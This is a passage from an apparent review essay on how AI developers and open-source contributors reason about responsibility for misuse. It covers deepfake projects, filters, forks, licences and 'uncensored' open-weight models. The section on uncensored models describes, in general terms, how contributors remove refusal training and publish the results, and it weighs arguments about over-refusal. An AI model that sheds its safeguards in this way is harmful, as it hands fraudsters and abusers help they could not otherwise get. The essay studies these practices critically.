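Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation between familiarity and worry would look the same if worried people read more about safety. Some probably do, since almost everyone who studies scalable oversight already suspected that supervision would be a problem. A person's job could also produce both the worry and the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Every average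 that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, so there were probably just seven. Their average on the off-switch statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. A gap would remain, but the 15% represents only three or four people.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a much better way to find a cause. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three warned about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same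 effect as the magazine article.

This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which a sceptic only needs to hear the argument. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A term of study might have more effect. Some respondents clearly knew the idea but not its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI. Others had heard the warnings but were more worried about something else. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

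### Employer, gender and country

Field's results also show how thin the evidence on employers is. On the five-point scale for "catastrophic risks are overstated", people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The averages for industry are consistent with a group of 14 people, and with about 57 academics, the 0.3 gap between the two groups could easily be luck. The gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to be luck, even with only seven safety researchers, but it follows almost by definition, because few people who think catastrophic risks are overstated take a job preventing them.

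In the much larger UCL survey, the differences between researchers in industry and universities were modest. Neither survey can show whether working at a company changes people's minds or whether companies attract and keep people who already think that way. To find out, someone would have to question the same researchers before and after they changed jobs.

The fullest recent evidence on gender and race concerns software in general. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a paid survey site, asking whether their employers made software with ethical problems and whether they could do anything about it. Women, disabled people and people of colour reported problems more often. They also felt more able to address them, which is perhaps surprising because studies of technology companies often describe such employees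 as unheard. Practitioners in general lacked the support they needed.

Each respondent described a different workplace, so a woman who reports more problems may be better at noticing them or may work for a worse company. The sample also makes it hard to tell which characteristic matters. Its two largest groups were white men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61), so a difference between them could be due to gender, race, country, or the kind of firm that employs them. Olson and colleagues tested some combinations of characteristics, but they call this analysis exploratory, and dividing 217 people by three or four characteristics leaves few in each group. Still, the result on gender fits with other surveys. Women in UCL's sample, who worried more about bias, were also more likely to want regulators to consider how AI affects different groups.

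Evidence on differences between countries is even scarcer. Of the UCL respondents who named a country, 8%, or about 300 people, worked in China. That would be enough to estimate Chinese researchers' views to within about six percentage points, self-selection aside, but the paper does not report their answers separately, and the questionnaire was in English. Bao surveyed only people at American institutions, so although Asian respondents made up 35% of the positive group and 20% of the sceptical one, those figures are poor evidence about engineers in China. An unusually large share of Olson's respondents, about a third, lived in Africa, but only about three of the 217 had an East Asian nationality. None of these surveys shows whether AI researchers in China worry more or less than those in the United States, which is a serious gap given how many products are now built on Chinese open-weight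 models.

### Many hands

Researchers accept responsibility more readily for systems than for discoveries. UCL's respondents mostly agreed that the creators of AI systems should answer for real-world impacts. Bao's respondents slightly disagreed, on average (2.8 out of 5), with a similar statement that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. They agreed more (3.7) that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself. The samples come from different years and countries, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But how readily people who write AI software accept responsibility for its use depends a great deal on whether they think of it as a system or as something more like a discovery.

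Most AI products contain the work of people who have never met. Scholars call the result the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can pin a failure on any one of them. Engineers may also feel responsible only for the task they were given, which can blind them to how people will use the result. *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an old case in which an engineer had to write a program to move an X-ray device to various heights above a table. A technician later set the device to "table-top height", and it crushed a patient. The technician had used a setting that the machine offered, and the engineer had met the specification, but whoever wrote the specification had not allowed for a person on the table.

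Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, asked 27 AI practitioners how they saw their own part in such failures. They worked at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but most also thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Whom they held responsible depended on their own place in the supply chain.

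The interviewees furthest upstream, who made general methods and tools, thought their work was too general to examine for harm. One academic had developed a way to tune machine-learning models and said its possible applications were nearly endless. When asked about misuse, he could think only of the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He said that if a customer's pipe ended up as a gun barrel, he did not know how he could have stopped it.

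An engineer in the middle of the supply chain built machine-translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he had not written it. His audience cared about speed and accuracy scores, so he did not check his translations for bias, and he assumed the next engineer would know about it. He believed the "final responsibility" lay with the client who put the service into use.

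Further down the supply chain, people could see the harms more clearly but could not always get at the cause. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machines had produced his images, so he could not judge the limits of his data. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients distrusted Facebook but depended on its headsets and distribution platform. He said his company was putting its "foundation on sand". Yet he too could leave some questions to others. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him turn a blind eye to certain social aspects of the work.

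Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity is essential for building large systems, but an engineer who needn't understand the neighbouring parts also doesn't learn how those parts affect people. Growth in the number of clients has a similar effect. One interviewee knew all his current clients and was confident that none did harm, but he expected to lose track once he had 10,000.

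Modularity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists it as one of four common barriers, along with the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture. Several of Widder and Nafus's interviewees gave simpler reasons. One had no time for ethics at work because no manager had asked him to work on it. Another worried that raising the subject with every customer would lose sales.

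People who work closer to users don't necessarily take on more responsibility. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a small interview study from 2019, found that developers who were committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility with their users. One developer, who worked on AI for healthcare, did feel directly responsible for the well-being of some of his users.

Engineers' concern seems to depend on whether they can picture a particular person affected by their work. In Widder and Nafus's study, members of a team developing a body scanner got on well enough to discuss ethical worries openly, and they scanned one another and shared their very personal reactions. Another interviewee watched a client's training videos of garment workers, whose shifts ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised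 that the system would mark people as idle when they were taking a break. She may have been the only person on her team to have watched the videos. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to act on how its software is used. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with its software.

Widder and Nafus found some of their interviewees through their own contacts, and only one of the 27 was a woman, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these attitudes are. The interviews also cannot show that a person's place in the supply chain causes the attitude, because someone who dislikes thinking about customers may well choose to write optimisation software.

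### Building on someone else's model

Far more developers now build on existing models than train their own. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build on existing models, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 reports of real harm in the public AI Incident Database. The developers worried about data (such as leaks of private information), model behavior (such as biased outputs) and misuse.

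Their awareness was high, but their practice was often poor, especially at the start of a project. Many did little about safety when they prepared for the work or chose a model. This is unfortunate, because a downstream developer probably has the most power when choosing a model. She can reject a badly documented model in an afternoon, but six months later, with a product built around it, she can only add filters, which may not be enough.

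They described a lack of concrete guidelines as their main obstacle. They also struggled with poor documentation, gaps in their own knowledge, the absence of standard safety tests, and weak methods for monitoring systems in use. Most of these problems are what one would expect among people who inherit a component they cannot inspect or repair. But blaming missing guidelines is also more comfortable for a developer than admitting she skipped the checks because she was in a hurry. Two teams with the same guidelines can behave very differently, and the study did not observe anyone at work.

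The sample was small and fairly inexperienced. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, plus five acquaintances. Nearly half of the survey respondents had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The survey statements came from the interviews, so the 86 respondents could confirm or reject obstacles but could not easily add new ones. The researchers also treated superintelligence as outside the scope of the interviews, so the results do not show whether downstream developers worry about losing control of AI.

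### One hiring tool, four parties

In an invented example, an insurance company uses AI to shortlist job applicants, and women do badly. A laboratory trained the underlying language model and released its weights. The model had learned from web text to faintly associate career breaks with weak candidates. A start-up fine-tuned it on several employers' past hiring decisions, which strengthened the association. A software firm built the result into a recruitment product and sold it to the insurer. The reasoning in the table is the kind that Widder and Nafus heard.

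| Party | What its staff regard as their job | Where they would send a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Good general language ability | To whoever decided to use the model for hiring |
| Start-up | Accurate prediction of past hiring decisions | To the employers who made those decisions |
| Software firm | A secure, reliable product | To the start-up, which produced the scores |
| Insurer | Filling vacancies quickly and lawfully | To the software firm, which said it had tested the tool |

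Everyone in the table could be telling the truth. Suppose the start-up did test for bias. Scores for men and women follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is slightly lower, by a fifth of a standard deviation. The start-up assumes that employers will interview about half of the applicants. At that cut-off, 500 of every 1,000 men and 421 of every 1,000 women pass. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, which satisfies the American rule of thumb that a rate below 80% suggests discrimination. The insurer, however, receives a huge number of applications and sets a much higher cut-off, which 23 of every 1,000 men and 14 of every 1,000 women pass. The model is unchanged, but the higher cut-off reduces the women's rate to 61% of the men's.

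*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of an AI system may not know about its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several parts are combined. The hiring tool has all three problems if the start-up also treats its test results as confidential. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly redirect blame to the others. The insurer may still be blamed, because newspapers will name it and not the other parties.

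One remedy, proposed in *What's my role?* (2024), is to define each party's duty while a system is still in development. The paper also discusses separate oversight bodies, so that nobody has to police work they are under pressure to finish. Robinson and colleagues object that searching for the party at fault makes engineers defensive and stops them learning from mistakes. They would spread responsibility among everyone involved, including users, according to how much power each has to change things. The danger is that a shared duty goes undone, which is roughly the problem the insurer and its suppliers started with.

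*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the main responsibility with the user but divide the rest according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For the hiring tool, the start-up could publish results for several cut-offs, and the insurer could report whom it shortlists. The laboratory's share is harder to decide. It contributed little to this particular harm, did not know about it, and lost control of the model when it released the weights. But if it had removed the association between career breaks and weak candidates before release, every hiring tool built on the model would have started out fairer.

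## How open-source contributors reason about misuse

Open-source contributors who accept Freedom 0 cannot refuse any user, and they rarely learn who has downloaded their code. Some still object strongly to how people use it. The most detailed account of their reasoning comes from volunteers who build face-swapping software, a technology with an unusually bad record of misuse.

### A face-swapping project that opposed pornography

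For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The paper cites a 2019 count in which 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women.

The project grew out of code that an anonymous Reddit user had posted. Its first leader copied the code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence that requires published derivatives to carry the same terms. The project's chat server and forum often had more than 500 users online at once.

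The leaders published a statement that the software was for ethical uses and not for changing faces without consent. They also banned any discussion of sexual content, under threat of immediate exclusion. One leader did not object to pornography itself, but he would not investigate whether the person in each user's footage had agreed to it. Members did not entirely agree on what was wrong, and some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without her consent as long as nobody else saw it.

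The software took a lot of manual work to set up, so users needed advice, and the leaders' main tool against misuse was refusing to advise anyone who wanted to make pornography. One leader admitted that users could hide this purpose: "they're not going to tell us". Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software and he could not stop the user anyway.

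Reputation mattered to them too. After the press linked the project to pornography, Google dropped it from search results, GitHub put it behind a login page and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statement responded to this treatment. Another said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a use he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral under the project's name.

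Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders were willing to talk about ethics. The leaders helped write the invitation, and one of them posted it in the project's chat server, where people they had banned probably would not have seen it. The study did not cover a rival project whose page linked to a pornography site. All 11 volunteers were men. The interviews are good evidence of how some people who oppose misuse explain why they can't stop it, but they don't show whether women who write open-source software would find that reasoning convincing.

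### Licences, filters and forks

Several members thought the licence left them unable to prevent misuse. "We can't do anything about that," one leader said of the freedom to use the software for any purpose. He was largely right about the legal position at the time, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But he had helped choose the GPL, and licences that forbid harmful uses already existed.

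The GPL also restricts less than he implied. The leaders could have added a filter that blocks nudity, but they could not have forbidden others to remove it. A moderator said that closing the code would "kill the project" by cutting off free help, which may be the more important reason for staying open.

The leaders did discuss a filter, and a watermark to identify fakes. Many members saw no point in either, since anyone could edit the code and remove them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that supports their view. Stability AI released its first Stable Diffusion image models with a filter for sexual content, but users who downloaded the models could easily disable it.

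Still, not everyone will remove a filter just because they can. One member said that people who want to make abusive pornography are mostly not interested in how the software works, so a restriction would stop a lot of them. Others were reassured that the software was hard to use, because they thought this kept out people with bad intentions. If difficulty deters such people, a filter should also deter some of them.

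The leaders worried more about forks. One argued that if they built in limits, someone would publish a copy without them, and users would move to a community with no ethical guidelines or moderators. A single skilled programmer could remove the filter for everyone.

Whether the filter is worth adding depends on how many people would move to a version without it, which the project's members could only guess. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a month want to make abusive videos with the software, and 50 of them know how to remove the filter. If those 50 keep the altered version to themselves, the filter stops the other 950. If one of them publishes it as a fork and 80% of the others find it, the filter stops only 190. Harmless users may also move to the fork and meet people there who are happy to help with pornography.

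Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, so that the model would need further training to generate them. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and found 186 sexual-image models derived from version 2, compared with 37,075 from version 1. They think this suggests that filtering training data works, but acknowledge that other differences between the versions may have contributed.

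However, the reported ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 non-sexual derivatives, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. People had mostly abandoned version 2 for all purposes. Among the few who used it, the ratio of sexual to other models was slightly under half that for version 1. Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for its next major model, in July 2023. This is close to what the face-swapping leaders had predicted, except that users went back to an older version and did not need a fork.

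In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models intended to depict identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had identified over 34,000 such models available for download, nearly all of them on Civitai, and users had downloaded them more than 15 million times. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily".

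Hundreds of users organised to save the models Civitai banned. By July they had uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so roughly one in ten had resurfaced on the site where the reporter looked. Others surely survive on private disks, and the rescued models may include the most popular ones. But the uploaders gave the rescued models meaningless names to avoid attention, which also hides them from casual users. Determined users did move to another site, as the fork argument predicts, but most of the banned models did not visibly reappear.

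### Whether someone else would have built it

Many project members believed that deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because the original code was already on many computers and rival programs were easy to find. When discussing a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software, one leader said that the people behind it would otherwise have used another app.

Members were right that closing the project would not have ended deepfakes, but their work may still have made a difference. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is close to zero if an equally good free program exists, and larger if the new one is better or easier to use. One leader said he wanted to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible. If he succeeded, the software let some people make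 deepfakes who otherwise could not have, and a few of them presumably had bad intentions.

Some members conceded that stopping would delay the technology but seemed to see no value in a delay. Two years without an easy face-swapping program would have spared some victims altogether and given legislators more time.

Every developer can also make this argument at the same time. If there were three equally good projects, the maintainers of each could truthfully say that closing theirs would change little, because users would switch to the other two. But if all three closed, many users would have no easy alternative. Widder and colleagues note that a general halt seemed impossible to members because the developers included volunteers, companies and governments that did not coordinate.

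Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy. A determined person can always find a pirated film, yet a 2023 study they cite concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a boy who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no legal substitute. But many offenders are minors with little technical skill, so even small obstacles may deter them.

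Abusers also depend on services that other people run. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the largest deepfake pornography website closed permanently after a critical provider withdrew. The closure also shut down the site's forums, where people could have traded advice, though the software survived.

A few members went further and argued that the remedy was more deepfakes, because people who have seen many fakes learn to distrust video. That distrust might help against political hoaxes, but it would also help politicians dismiss genuine footage, and it does nothing for a woman in a pornographic video that every viewer knows is fake. Others thought deepfakes were too crude to pose an ethical problem. That was debatable when Widder and colleagues interviewed them and is now plainly out of date, since Kamachee and colleagues have seen sexual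 deepfakes they could not distinguish from real video.

### Whether a tool is neutral

One contributor said that blaming the face-swapping project for misuse would be like blaming the makers of paint and canvas. Others compared it to Photoshop. They had a point, because the same code can produce satire, film effects or pornography, and no part of it is specific to pornography.

But a tool's design affects how people use it, as members themselves implied when they said that difficult software kept abusers away. How people have used the tool matters too. Most edited photographs are harmless, whereas most deepfakes online in 2019 were abusive, though that count covered published videos from every program and this project's own record may have been better. The leaders also behaved as if they shared some responsibility with users, much like a paint shop that bans customers for asking how to paint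 something offensive.

GitHub has tried to judge projects by their purpose. Its 2024 proposal, *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, would ban projects that are "designed for" or promote non-consensual intimate images or disinformation, but leave general-purpose tools alone. GitHub already treated malware this way, banning actively harmful projects but allowing attack code shared for security research. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, reports in *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (2024) that the rule took effect in May 2024 and that GitHub later removed several repositories, including a leading face-swapping program.

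One user who commented on the proposal on GitHub pointed out that Stable Diffusion would count as a legitimate general tool even though people commonly make deepfakes with it. Another asked who would decide what counts as misinformation. A rule about purpose works well for apps that only undress people in photographs, but it helps much less with a general tool that many people abuse. The undressing apps have few defenders, and Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes that the European Union and the UK have taken steps to ban them.

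### What open code helps to fix

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how a system is built from harms that come from how people use it. If an open-source face-swapping program distorts the faces of people with dark skin, anyone can read the code, trace the fault and propose a repair, and the project's history shows who wrote the faulty lines. One member described a closed-source face-swapping app in which the developer had hidden cryptocurrency-mining software. Volunteers would have had a good chance of catching this if they could have read the code.

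When someone makes abusive pornography with the program, there is no bug to fix. The code works as its developers intended, and every improvement makes the abuse more convincing. Extra reviewers don't help, because they can inspect the code but not what people do with it. Openness makes the problem worse, because abusers don't have to write the software themselves.

Widder and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, because features such as a filter or an awkward set-up process influence how people use a program. The distinction helps explain why so much advice on ethical AI is poorly suited to open source. A guide for TensorFlow, a widely used open-source library, tells developers to start by asking whom they are building for and how those people will use the result. Unlike a company with ten clients, the maintainer of a public repository usually can't answer those questions.

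Widder and colleagues suggest some remedies that do not require control over users. For example, a project could teach its users what deepfakes do to victims. Websites such as GitHub could also show more clearly how a project is later used, so that its developers' reputations depend on that use.

Openness probably benefits open-weight models less than it benefits open-source code, because reviewers can't find a faulty line in a file of weights, but it exposes them to misuse just as much.

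### Hobbyists who publish image models

For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune existing image models. Most did it as a hobby. The group included a hair designer whose model drew Afro hairstyles and a physiotherapist who made educational materials.

All 19 participants recognised that models that produce sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm once public. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm, and participants generally expected strict moderation to attract more users in the long run. One participant had come across harmful models while combining other people's work into her own, and now tested models before using them.

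The other seven had reservations about strict rules because they doubted that they could guarantee the safety of their own models, not because they wanted to protect harmful ones. They did not know everything that the underlying models could produce, and strangers might misuse or remix their work. Participants also worried that strict rules would limit creativity. One made memes of football players and feared that a ban on depicting real people would prohibit harmless jokes. Another said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences often want offensive images.

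Many model makers described their models as out of their control after release. One had seen pornography that other people made with his model against his wishes. They felt powerless because they could not see what people did with a downloaded file. Commitment to Freedom 0, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, can't explain this feeling, because several wanted legal ownership of their models and some wanted to be able to block users who made unethical images. They were less consistent about respecting other people's ownership, and often trained their models on artwork they had collected online without confirming the licence.

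The makers paid more attention to the norms of their own communities than to the platforms' policies, which they found vague. Seventeen relied heavily on other makers for advice and feedback, mostly in Discord groups. One said no serious maker would risk being flagged by the community. But these communities mainly protected their members from one another, with rules about credit and copying. They strictly enforced rules against explicit harms only when a member was affected. The face-swapping project had strict rules on sexual content, so a close community can protect outsiders, but only if its members decide to.

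Six makers shared their work only in private channels with people they trusted. Sharing this way preserves some of the control that makers lose when they publish, but it reaches fewer people.

The researchers inferred the split between 12 and 7 from long conversations rather than a vote. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues noticed signs that people were trying to sound responsible, and changed their questions to reduce this. Someone who makes models of real women for pornography is also unlikely to volunteer for a 75-minute call about responsible development. True support for prohibition among makers could therefore be lower.

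### Good for the public and a security risk

Developers in general are enthusiastic about open-source AI but divided about its safety. Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* reports on a March 2025 poll of over 1,000 users of the programming website, 86% of whom agreed that open-source AI serves the public's best interest. Asked whether it is a security risk, 44% said yes and 48% said no. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% (86 + 44 − 100) thought that open-source AI serves the public and is also a security risk, which is more than two thirds of those who saw a security risk.

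The first view is about the overall balance of benefits and risks, and the second is about one of those risks. A programmer might run an open-weight model on her hospital's own computers so that patient records never leave the building. She can adapt the model and keep using it even if its maker goes bankrupt. She also knows that the file she downloaded might contain something malicious, and that a fraudster could use the same model to write convincing letters to the hospital's patients. She might call the model a security risk and still prefer it to depending on an outside company.

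Stack Overflow's write-up does not define "security risk" and discusses the result in terms of maintaining and defending software, so some of the 44% may have been thinking of vulnerable code rather than misuse. The respondents were also already well disposed to open source, since 82% had experience with it and 57% liked maintaining such projects or giving feedback on them. Concerns about vulnerable code or misuse may have little to do with day-to-day choices. In a survey for Mozilla of more than 950 developers, cost and privacy were the top reasons for choosing a model.

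### The case for models that do not refuse

AI companies usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons. Some contributors remove this training from open-weight models and publish the results, which they often call "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 3,471 original models of this kind, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 by at least 1,055 producers. Most producers (61%) published only one. Output rose from about 89 to about 338 models a month after a tool that automated the work came out in November 2025.

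One argument for these models is user autonomy, which extends Freedom 0 from programs to models. A word processor lets people type anything, and on this view an adult who runs a model on her own computer should not need a company's permission to write a violent novel or ask about drug doses. A model that refuses harmful requests will inevitably refuse some harmless ones, because it often can't distinguish a crime writer from a criminal.

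Critics can object that autonomy covers what people do to themselves, and the victims of fraud or deepfakes never agreed to anything. Defenders can answer, as in the neutrality argument, that the fraudster is to blame and that fraud is already illegal. This answer is fairly convincing for an insulting poem, which the user could have written unaided, but much weaker for working malware that the user could not have produced without the model.

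Another argument is that refusals reflect the politics and customs of whoever trained the model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, developed a way to find the subjects a model will not discuss. They found signs of Chinese Communist Party censorship in a version of DeepSeek's R1 but few in Perplexity's retrained version, although some of the refusals reappeared in a compressed copy of that version. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals across models and question languages, and found that some models refused much more often than others. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model did not know the politician it was asked about.

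A user in Taipei has good reason to resent another government's taboos in her software, but retraining like Perplexity's can target those particular refusals. Removing every refusal to fix a political bias also removes the ones about weapons, which people of most political views would want to keep. The best counterargument is that whoever decides which refusals to keep will also have political views.

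Researchers have more practical reasons. Security specialists may need a model that will attack a test system, and people who build filters need examples of what to block. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares the removal of refusals on newer and older models. In its ethics statement, the research team acknowledged that its models could be used for good or bad purposes, and justified releasing them mainly on the grounds that comparable ones were already public. The team kept the models' answers to harmful prompts private and added use restrictions to many of the licences. It also withheld five models because the original developer's terms might forbid sharing them, not because they were more dangerous.

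This is a more careful version of the inevitability argument. The team claimed only that comparable models were available, not that they worked equally well, so a more effective one could still add some risk. The justification also becomes easier with each release, because the next publisher can point to one more model. Research does not always require a public upload. A team could send its models to researchers who ask, although this would favour people affiliated with universities.

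It is hard to know how people use these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend them. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total and cybersecurity tools 16%. An AI model sorted the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy. The count also leaves out people who don't publish code, such as novelists using the models at home or criminals keeping their tools private. The applications averaged about seven stars each (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark), so most seem to have had few followers.

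Much of the disagreement is about how well refusals worked in the first place, which is also disputed in the policy debate over open weights. Publishing a model that never refuses removes a real barrier if most people who want help with a fraud give up when a model declines, but it changes little if they would just try another model.

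## Licences, model documentation and community rules

A contributor who worries about misuse but wants to keep publishing can forbid harmful uses in the licence, describe the risks in the documentation, or limit who gets help and downloads. The contributor gives up much less this way than by abandoning the project, but most of these measures work only if strangers cooperate.

### From human rights to lists of forbidden uses

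Supporters of the Ethical Source movement want developers to have a say in how people use their software. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), an American law firm, described three early licences of this kind. The Anti 996 License requires users to obey labour law. The Vaccine License requires them to vaccinate themselves and their children. The Hippocratic License bars anyone from using the software to violate human rights law. Users of a program built from components under all three would have to meet all three conditions.

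Version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1*, grants "broad permission, if consistent with Human Rights Laws and Human Rights Principles". Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) describes the launch of version 3.0 in October 2021 by the Organization for Ethical Source and a legal group. The new version refers to specific international agreements, and maintainers can add modules on subjects such as labour rights. It also gives victims of abuses a right to sue, which matters because a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have the money or the evidence to do so. The Organization for Ethical Source's *The Hippocratic License* acknowledges that no legal remedy is likely to deter a state that violates human rights.

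Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, list forbidden uses instead of appealing to human rights in general. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 clauses from seven such licences and reduced them to 22 restrictions. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Other clauses forbid imitating a real person's face or voice without consent, or giving medical advice without professional oversight. One robotics software developer wanted a ban on destroying people or property, a restriction that licences for other kinds of software did not include.

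### How a restriction reaches the next user

OpenRAIL licences are the more permissive type of RAIL licence. According to the RAIL Initiative, they allow free commercial use, but their restrictions also apply to derivatives. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of one of these licences, quotes the clause that requires anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user.

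Suppose a laboratory publishes an image model under an OpenRAIL licence. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to imitate old postcards, and a start-up builds her version into a greetings-card app. The hobbyist has to bind the start-up to the licence's restrictions on use, and the start-up has to bind its customers. If the hobbyist uploads her version under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with almost no conditions, the start-up will reasonably assume it can use the model however it likes.

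Licensing mistakes are common. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that when derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to MIT or Apache 2.0, permissive licences that don't contain Google's restrictions.

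Even fewer restrictions reach finished software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 GitHub projects, checking that each project's code called the model. When a model's licence restricted its use, only 0.4% of downstream projects kept a licence of that type. Across all models, the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of model-to-project links.

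These figures may overstate how many developers broke the rules. Many programs contain no copy of the model and download it from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers could argue that they never redistributed the model, and that the MIT licence covers only their own code. But someone who reads the project's licence still won't see the model's restrictions. Carelessness seems a more likely cause than defiance, because Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts.

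### How many models have restrictions

RAIL licences spread very quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found them on 1% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700) in January 2024. In a follow-up study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found them on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The number of RAIL-licensed models had nearly doubled, to about 78,000, but their share had halved, so the study's description of continued growth is true only of the number. Jewitt and colleagues put the share at 19% in the same spring, a difference probably due to how the two teams classified some companies' custom licences.

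Restrictions are somewhat more common on the most widely used models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 21% had an acceptable-use policy, either in the licence or alongside it. Another 19% were Qwen models from Alibaba, which publishes a usage policy on its website but does not mention it in the models' documentation.

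Adoption of these licences is a poor measure of how many developers are worried. Image generators were the most common type of model under them in 2024, because Stable Diffusion was released under one and its derivatives had to keep it. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned version under the same terms may be doing so only because the licence requires it.

A tool that builds custom RAIL licences gives better evidence of deliberate choice. People used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months, and about half of those licences changed the standard set of restrictions. People chose clauses about disinformation more often than clauses about war or injury, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to the kinds of model involved. Nearly half of the licences covered source code, so some people who write ordinary software also want to rule out certain uses. But 308 is very few compared with the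 hundreds of thousands of models that people published with standard licences.

Developers also change their minds about restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back.

### Who could enforce a restriction

An ordinary open-source licence relies on copyright. Nobody may copy the code without the author's permission, and the licence grants that permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks the conditions infringes copyright even if they never clicked "I agree".

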